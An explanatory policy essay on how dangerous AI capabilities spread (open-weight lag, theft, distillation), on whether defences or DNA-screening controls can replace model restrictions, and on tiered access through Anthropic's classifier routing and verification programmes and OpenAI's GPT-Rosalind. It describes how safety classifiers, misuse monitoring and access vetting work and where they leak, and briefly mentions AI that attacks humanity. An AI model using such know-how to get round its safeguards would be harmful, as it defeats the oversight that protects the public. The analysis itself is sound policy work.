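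Once a model's weights are public, the remaining cost is running it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with each of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The largest models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

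### Hacking and biology

It is not clear whether hacking skill spreads faster or slower than general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it spreads more slowly, and CAISI's suggest the opposite for GLM-5.2. The lag also depends on the kind of hacking. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, separate tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI treats the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

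A model's popularity with users is a poor guide to its dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rose to the top tier of user-preference rankings in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks built on real browser flaws, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders watching it.

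Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models with hacking capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cited this finding in arguing that the US can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

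Other evidence is less dramatic. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported the security firm Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying unrestricted rivals as dangerous. But a lag of about half a year fits most of this evidence. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model released in November had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

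Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology. Supporters of central processing need one most there, because that is where their case is strongest. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. On a general test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8. This suggests a short lag in scientific knowledge, but every leading model scores above 90% on the test, so it can't show much of a gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both biology tasks and hacking. AISI warns against applying its own hacking results to other capabilities.

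### Theft, leaks and distillation

Capabilities can also spread through theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights gets everything the developer paid for. Choussat explains that weights are hard to protect because researchers need access to them, the chips must hold them unencrypted while the model runs, and an attacker can also go through a supplier or a bribed employee. He doubts that any company could keep out a determined government without state help. When he wrote in November 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had been caught stealing another's weights.

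Cheaper training adds to the danger of theft, because more companies will hold valuable models and many will have weak security. A government also cannot undo a theft. In 2017 hackers published a Windows hacking tool that they had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had about a month's warning to prepare a fix, but Russian hackers still used the tool that summer in an attack that did more than $10 billion of damage.

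People who have permission to hold a model's weights can leak them, which is presumably how Meta's LLaMA got out in 2023. Vetting users helps less when each of them receives a copy, because a single careless or disgruntled user can make the weights public.

Distillation requires no access to a model's weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's skill at a fraction of the original research cost. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. The evidence about particular models is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models, but Axios' *China's new open-source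 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treats this as unproven.

Distillation would also be a problem for central processing. If the authority offered the public a medical AI that refused weapons requests, a rival could still collect millions of its permitted answers about diseases and the immune system, and use them to help build a capable biology model without the refusals. The rival's model might lack some dangerous skills, because a model learns less about tasks its teacher refused. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks.

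### The comparison with cryptography

Choussat thinks cryptography is a better guide to AI's future than nuclear weapons. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million today) for each of its codebreaking machines. Later cryptographers needed computers that cost millions. These prices helped the US government keep a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography for more than thirty years. In the 1970s academic researchers rediscovered and published methods that government scientists had kept secret. Ordinary computers were at first too slow to run them well, but by the early 1990s they were fast enough. The government tried export controls and the Clipper chip, which would have given it a way into encrypted calls, but by about 2000 it had lost control of cryptography.

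Like encryption software, AI models can be copied at almost no cost, and independent researchers can rediscover what a government hides. But while a programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, training a leading AI model still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make and governments can count. Leading AI laboratories have also largely stopped publishing their best methods. Governments therefore have more ways to restrict AI than they had with cryptography, at least while training remains expensive.

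The consequences of losing control differ too. The government's failure to control encryption turned out well because encryption favours defenders. Choussat says the same failure would have been a disaster if cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen. The history shows that a high price can sustain a monopoly, which weakens as the price falls, but not whether AI will favour attackers.

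### The nonproliferation window

The richest developers will probably discover a dangerous capability first, and for a time nobody else will be able to afford it. Choussat calls this period the nonproliferation window. A government can use this time to study the capability and decide how strictly to control it.

If the leader spends C and another group can afford B, solving the cost formula for time gives a window of log(C/B) / log(g) years for that group. If g is 3, a group with half the leader's budget catches up in about seven and a half months. A group with a hundredth needs just over four years, and one with a ten-thousandth needs more than eight.

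The first result is close to the lag the evaluators measured, but the match may be partly coincidence, because distillation and shared research also help followers catch up. If the first group to catch up releases its model's weights, everyone gains access at once, including groups that would otherwise have waited eight years. Contrary to Choussat's view, voluntary release currently looks like a greater danger than cheaper training, because a few well-funded companies are giving away models that hardly anyone else could afford to train.

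Governments and developers can lengthen the window by keeping methods secret, restricting chip exports and protecting weights. If such measures reduced g from 3 to 2, the group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about six and a half years. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Developers can also delay releasing weights. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Choussat adds that AI that can do AI research might let the leaders pull further ahead, since everyone else would still depend on human researchers.

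Controls on chips may do little to stop a developer that already has a strong model from improving it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to the later stages of training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The two models came out about two months apart. A regulator that watched only for very large new training runs could have missed the improvement.

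An authority that controls only its own models can protect their weights and limit distillation, but it does not reduce a rival's budget or stop the rival from finding better methods. It only gains time, which is still useful if defenders act on it. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the organisations with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so a few months' delay would probably protect far fewer people from a new pathogen.

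## Could defences or controls on materials do the job instead?

If restrictions on AI models only delay the danger, governments could use the delay to build defences. They could also control the materials needed to make weapons instead of restricting the models. Several writers prefer these approaches because neither gives a single authority control over AI. Choussat supports both but thinks they cannot replace restrictions on the most powerful models.

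### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. It would speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, preferably ones that work without a central authority. Air filters fit this description well because they remove even unidentified germs from a room, and a school can install them without waiting for a national programme.

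Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that anyone can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends preparing for their arrival, which she calls more realistic and less authoritarian. She calls the time to prepare an adaptation buffer, meaning the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). This is essentially Choussat's nonproliferation window, but Choussat wants governments to use it to take control of the capability, while Toner wants society to use it to become less vulnerable.

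*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for preparing in this way. Controlling which systems people build and share gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on this work and on Buterin's, and add a political reason. They expect that a catastrophe would lead governments to seize powers over AI that voters would reject today, and that these powers would make authoritarian rule easier. Anyone who fears concentrated power should therefore want defences in place before a catastrophe. They think good defences could provide security without the concentrated power that Choussat considers necessary for it.

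### Defending against every weapon

Choussat answered proposals like these in an online discussion with another writer. His main objection, which he also makes in the October post, is that defences would have to cover every possible weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. He grants that wastewater monitoring, DNA screening and customer checks might together be enough against ordinary bioweapons, but he expects outbreak monitoring and antibiotics to start failing against mirror life. He thinks it very unlikely that every superweapon will have a good defence, especially one that doesn't need massive central investment.

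He also argues that even excellent defences would take time to install everywhere, and that until then governments would have to keep the most powerful AI to themselves. Nobody can recall a powerful model once people have copies, so releasing it early is a bet that the defences will work. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout supports him on the delay. It was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the think tank IFP.

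A small calculation shows why covering everything is hard. Suppose there are ten types of weapon, and the defence against each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

More weapons make this worse. With 100 types and defences that are each 99% reliable, the chance of covering them all is about 37%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every weapon needs its own defence. Suppose six of the ten weapons are airborne diseases, and one general defence, such as clean indoor air, has a 90% chance of stopping all six. Then only five defences have to work, and the chance of full coverage rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. If a general defence with a 90% chance of working could back up all ten separate defences, the chance of full coverage would be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.35), or about 93%.

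No known defence works against every kind of weapon. Air filters, for example, do nothing against hacking. But some defences work against weapons that nobody has invented yet, and counting weapons separately overlooks this. An air filter catches particles by their physical properties, so it should also catch mirror bacteria, although it would not protect crops. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), recommends investing in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures that use AI. Some of these could work against many diseases.

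The calculation also assumes that each defence works fully or not at all. A defence that halved the deaths from a pandemic would count as a failure, even though it could allow a society to survive. Choussat's objection is therefore strongest for weapons that would end civilisation unless the defence were nearly perfect.

### Do defensive costs grow exponentially?

In a footnote to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Choussat argues that as threats and attackers multiply, spending on defence has to grow exponentially, while spending on attack grows only linearly because attackers can concentrate on whatever is least protected. His examples are that launching two pandemics at once costs much less than preparing for several, and that a country that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors can still lose to an enemy that builds faster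 missiles, builds more of them, or hides a bomb in a shipping container.

These examples support the claim that attacking can be far cheaper than defending. They do not show exponential growth, which Choussat asserts without deriving. If each of n threats needs its own defence, and each defence costs d, then:

total cost of defence = n × d

The defender's disadvantage grows with the number of threats, but only in proportion to it. Defending against more threats takes proportionally more resources, while an attacker who needs only one gap uses about the same amount however many threats there are.

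The cost of defence would grow exponentially with the number of threats if defenders had to prepare separately for every combination, since ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways. Two simultaneous pandemics would require more hospital beds and a second vaccine, but no separate preparation for the combination, and masks and air filters would help against both. Defence spending could also rise exponentially over time if AI kept doubling the number of threats. Choussat gives no reason to expect this, though he said he would develop the argument in a later post.

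His conclusion could hold without the exponential claim. Costs that grow only linearly can still become unaffordable if each defence is expensive and there are many threats. But then the answer depends on actual prices, and he gives none for the weapons that concern him most.

### What happens as both sides invest more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the effects of AI on security, modelled ground invasions and software attacks. In their models, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

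A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

When p is 10%, attackers have about 9 usable flaws. At 50% they have 25, because better searching has helped them more than it has helped the defenders. At 90% they have 9 again, and at 99% they have about one, because by then the defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

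So AI that makes it easier to search for flaws could be dangerous for a while and then leave software safer. The example assumes that defenders search as well as attackers do and install every fix. It also assumes a limited supply of flaws, and Choussat would probably reject that assumption for weapons in general, because he expects superintelligent AI to keep inventing new kinds of weapons. The model gives a reason to expect defenders to catch up in hacking, but little reason to expect the same in pandemics, because nobody can make people immune to every pathogen.

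### The historical record

Political scientists have long argued about whether wars become more common when attacking is easier. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds the evidence "decidedly mixed". In support of the theory, nuclear weapons favour defenders, and the major powers have kept the peace since those weapons arrived. Distance also favours defenders, and states that share a border fight much more often than distant ones. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that there is no single balance to measure.

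Maxwell Tabarrok used a longer record to argue that technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence much. He found almost no long-run trend in the share of people killed in war between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to nuclear missiles. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. Hackers, for instance, need secure computers, so a technology that makes hacking easier also threatens them.

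In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that war deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence, because wars can last longer and kill more people when defence is strong, as in the First World War. He also points out that a temporary advantage can be enough for one society to destroy another. Stronger neighbours have done this many times in history, and a later recovery of the balance did not help the societies they destroyed.

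O'Keefe's other two reasons concern the worst cases. First, an AI that attacked humanity might not need to defend itself against its own weapon, since poisoned air would kill people and leave machines running. Second, the deadliest wars have become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each century since have done so. One commenter suggested that this is because more of the world now fights at the same time, not because weapons are deadlier. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the global total. O'Keefe called this a good point.

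O'Keefe was writing about AI that tries to seize power, but his argument also weakens Tabarrok's case against Choussat. A terrorist who expects to die has little to defend, so Tabarrok's explanation for the stability does not apply. Long-run averages are also weak evidence about a weapon that would have to work only once. Given the record, Choussat still has some burden to explain why AI will break a pattern that cheap computing did not, but the record cannot prove that such a weapon is impossible.

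### Bargaining with many armed groups

Defenders can also try to reach agreements with potential attackers or threaten to retaliate. Choussat replies that deterrence becomes less reliable as more parties are armed. He adds that even rational owners of such weapons could fight because they hide information from one another, fail to coordinate or want incompatible things.

An increase in the number of owners can greatly raise the risk that somebody uses such a weapon, even if each owner is very cautious. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of using one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is about 0.9% with nine owners and about 63% with 1,000.

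The figure of 0.1% is invented, and real owners watch and influence each other. But deterrence would have to become much more reliable as the number of owners grew, and it is hard to see why it would. This is the most convincing of Choussat's three replies, but it applies only once many people have the weapons, so it gives no reason to restrict AI rather than materials.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

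The best-developed control on materials is screening of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order by mail or make on a benchtop synthesizer. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to IFP's report, its researchers and their partners assessed more than 200 other places to interrupt a biological attack and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, and a DNA order reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

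Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was voluntary for two decades, and many suppliers did it badly or not at all. Suppliers that screened bore the cost, while everyone else shared the benefit. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers only had to declare that they screened. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace these rules.

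The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified program has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

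It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president could also change it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Two bipartisan bills could fill the gaps, but neither has become law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which went to committee in January, would require the Commerce Department to write regulations. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as also in committee. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

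Other governments are moving in the same direction. The European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the UK has called mandatory screening a priority. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP's report gives the example of a German company that adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for US grants.

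### How much protection screening offers

According to IFP's report, screening DNA orders can deter attackers even if some suppliers don't do it, because an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order. The report compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, since thieves could not tell which cars did. In the report's model of DNA orders, screening achieves little until more than half of suppliers do it, and reduces the risk substantially at 70% to 80%.

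The comparison with car theft is limited because a thief wants to steal many cars and stay out of prison, while a terrorist may need only one delivery and may not fear arrest. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the report. In the report's model, screening fails if attackers can easily identify a supplier that does not screen. The new American policy may make such suppliers easier to identify, since researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, although uncertified suppliers may screen as well.

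AI can help people disguise dangerous sequences, but developers have so far improved the screening software in response. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently updated programs on fragments of proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. According to IFP's report, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function, so a disguise that evades screening might also ruin the weapon.

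Short pieces of DNA are harder to control because more companies make them and it is harder to tell what each piece is for. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the 50-nucleotide threshold for these reasons. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the policy leaves out the many machines already in use, and that researchers can alter existing organisms without making DNA from scratch. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

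Even supporters of screening have become more cautious. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio in November, says that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because techniques for joining short pieces have improved. It also warns that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless developers update them. Sentinel Bio remains optimistic about fixing these problems, but says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped working well. It is starting a programme on other controls, including checks at contract laboratories and on live pathogens.

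### When model safeguards leak

If a weapon still requires synthetic DNA or a controlled pathogen, a check on that material can work even after every safeguard on the AI model has failed. The screening company does not need to know which model a customer used, or whether anyone removed its restrictions. Such checks matter because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of specialised biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025.

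Controls on nuclear weapons are a precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that they were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even then, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

Laboratory controls also reduce accidents, which an AI model would not prevent by refusing weapons requests. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and workers in poorly equipped laboratories who intend no harm. Tracking dangerous materials and training staff would make their work safer and theft harder.

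Physical controls and model restrictions are not completely independent, since an AI good enough to design a pathogen might also help someone get past a physical check. But an attacker who has to defeat both has a harder task than one who faces only one. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND plan that recommends such layers. Its nine measures include limits on access to sensitive information, controls on materials, detection of misuse, and better public health preparation, which could deter attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed.

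### Would policing materials take more surveillance than policing AI?

Choussat's third reply is that future weapons may be too cheap for controls on materials to work. A weapon's price is a poor guide to how many people it can kill. A nuclear bomb takes billions of dollars to develop and destroys one city, while an engineered disease could kill hundreds of millions of people for much less. If AI lowers the cost further, attackers may need only common supplies. Preventing mirror life, for example, might mean monitoring every order and every biology laboratory on Earth, including hidden ones. Choussat argues that a government able to do that could have used the same power to restrict superintelligent AI in the first place.

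Screening DNA orders seems workable against today's bioweapons, and it does not require a government to control anyone's AI. A few hundred DNA suppliers are much easier to supervise than every laboratory, and the checks are cheap. IFP's report cites a study in which AI cut the cost of vetting a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, on orders that typically cost $70 to $210.

The reply is more plausible for weapons that need no unusual ingredients. But as Choussat himself argues, policing AI also becomes more intrusive as training costs fall. He compares the difficulty of controlling materials in the future with that of controlling AI early, while only a few AI laboratories can build it. This comparison is fair if a government acts early and its monopoly lasts. Otherwise, the government may eventually have to inspect both computers and laboratories, and nobody has estimated which would take more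 surveillance.

### Defences and the limit on what is safe to release

Choussat nevertheless concedes that defences are worth building because they raise the level of capability that an authority can safely release. If the world had a good defence against mirror life but none against insect-sized drones, he writes, the public could receive AI able to design mirror life but not AI able to design the drones. An authority could then relax restrictions as more defences came into use.

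This brings Choussat closer to Toner than his criticism of her suggests. Both would use the period before a capability spreads to prepare for it, and they disagree mainly about whether defences can ever catch up with the most powerful AI. Before each release, Choussat's rule would require an authority to test which weapons the model could help someone make and whether the defences against them already worked where people lived.

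## How do AI companies already give different users different access?

Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld some biology and hacking abilities from the public but offered them to verified users, people or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This practice, called tiered access, is the closest existing equivalent to Choussat's central processing.

### Project Glasswing

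Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. In March 2026 it accidentally published a draft blog post that described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11% after the news, according to Fortune (2026). In April Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

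Anthropic chose the members. SecurityWeek reported that by August Anthropic was adding more alongside US government partners, concentrating on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. This order is sensible if the aim is to repair as much important software as possible within a few months, but it passes over small companies and volunteers, whose code often runs inside the same systems.

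Anthropic announced some help for them in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. It also put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Security gives customers the model's findings but doesn't let them use the model for arbitrary tasks.

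### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has released later versions the same way, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

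A safety classifier reads the messages between the user and Fable. If it detects a restricted task, the system sends the request to a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus family. At launch that model was Opus 4.8, and Anthropic planned to tell users whenever this switch happened, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. Developers who build software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains.

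When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, sending the request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. A student whose question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic could therefore start with a very broad classifier. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It retrained the classifier in August to allow everyday health questions, clinical work and biology lessons.

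In September, Fable 5.1 relaxed the limits on security work. Users could now ask it to find flaws in software, but not to write programs that exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and the company's other pages describe roughly this division:

| Request | Ordinary Fable user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions and school biology | Fable answers | Same |
| Finding flaws in software | Fable answers | Same |
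| Penetration testing and writing exploits | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Mythos can help, depending on the approval |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Goes to Opus 5 | Mythos can help, depending on the approval |
| Ransomware and mass data theft | Blocked | Blocked |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the restrictions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, because weaker models finished some tasks that Fable did not. In November, the two versions of the 5.2 model differed by less than a point on a test of scientific computing. The restrictions probably affect most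 users little, but they matter a great deal to scientists who design proteins. Nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their chosen target in the laboratory, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field.

Restricting only the strongest model doesn't work for long. On a later protein-design test, Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, which beat Mythos 5.1 (79.1%) and came close to Mythos 5.2 (85.1%). Anthropic therefore has to restrict dangerous uses across its whole range and revise those restrictions each time a cheaper model improves.

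### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help people develop advanced language models, at first without telling them. It estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. After users complained, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic had originally argued that hiding the limits avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms.

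Choussat's list of restricted fields includes AI research, and a concealed limit somewhat resembles the backdoor he mentions. The reaction suggests that paying customers will object to secret restrictions even when the restrictions affect few of them. Such restrictions may also be hard to keep secret, since people who use a model for work all day notice when its answers get worse.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

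Security workers can ask Anthropic to lift some blocks through its Cyber Verification Program. The security company Cycode explained when it joined that Anthropic doesn't unlock activities with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, for anyone. Verified users can do blocked activities that have clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw to prove that it is serious.

The programme began in April with one level of access and now has three. Anthropic says organisations that use Claude through the developer platform or an Enterprise contract can apply for any of them, while subscribers on cheaper plans can apply only for the one called Defense Access. Nobody needs approval to review code, fix known flaws or look for weaknesses in their own software.

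An approval covers one organisation's account. In a notice that a successful applicant posted online, Anthropic (2026) warned that the approval would not carry over to a personal workspace or a newly created organisation. This stops people from passing their approval to others, but a consultant who works for several clients may need several approvals.

Approval was quick for at least one early applicant. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, reported being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. A same-day decision leaves little time to investigate an applicant's background.

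Biologists have waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in what became its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It told scientists that month that other biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models for professional research. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. By November, it was inviting life sciences researchers to apply to the programme, which relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place.

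Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Many businesses dislike this, so Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated checks on data held in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it would work badly if the people misusing the model ran the customer's organisation. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. Anthropic's announcements of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't give the grounds on which it would withdraw an approval.

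### GPT-Rosalind

For biology, OpenAI instead made a separate family of models for verified scientists. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for US organisations only, citing risks such as someone using it to make a virus more infectious, according to AI Directory.

OpenAI then widened access in stages. In May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme for people building defences against disease. OpenAI pays for their use of the model, and qualified people from any country can apply. The first participants included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI also gave access to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. This tiered access supports the defences that Toner and Buterin favour, because defenders get the capability before the public does.

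In June OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It ended the trial phase on 11 September, according to a note added to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. In October it added free access for eligible academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

The version released in June was only slightly better at science than GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on a genomics test, compared with 20.4%. The more important difference is that OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The company's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes this training and says that the main safeguard is the choice of who may use it. The model still refuses malicious requests that would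 meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's restrictions on hacking.

OpenAI uses automated classifiers and, in some cases, specialists to look for signs that customers are misusing this model, such as work that doesn't match their approved purpose, but it decided not to block answers in real time. If it finds such signs, it can ask for an explanation, demand better security, or narrow or revoke the customer's access. This means a scientist with an unusual but legitimate project isn't repeatedly blocked, though a dishonest one might get a dangerous answer before anyone checks.

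Vetting can also fail when the danger comes from a qualified insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would probably have passed any check of his employer and qualifications. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by requiring customers to have insider-risk controls, which a large drug company is likely to have but a small laboratory may not.

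OpenAI now divides GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and Research is for more advanced biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly because it has checked Research users more thoroughly. Only Research users can get the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and so far only a limited number of them have it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) again includes trust-based access among the safeguards.

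### A virologist applies

Suppose Dr Reyes runs a small virology laboratory at an American university. She wants to know why a vaccine protects some children poorly, and her cell cultures keep failing. Fable will explain how vaccines work, but when she asks for help with her experiments, the classifier detects virology and sends the question to Opus 5. She decides to apply for access to GPT-Rosalind.

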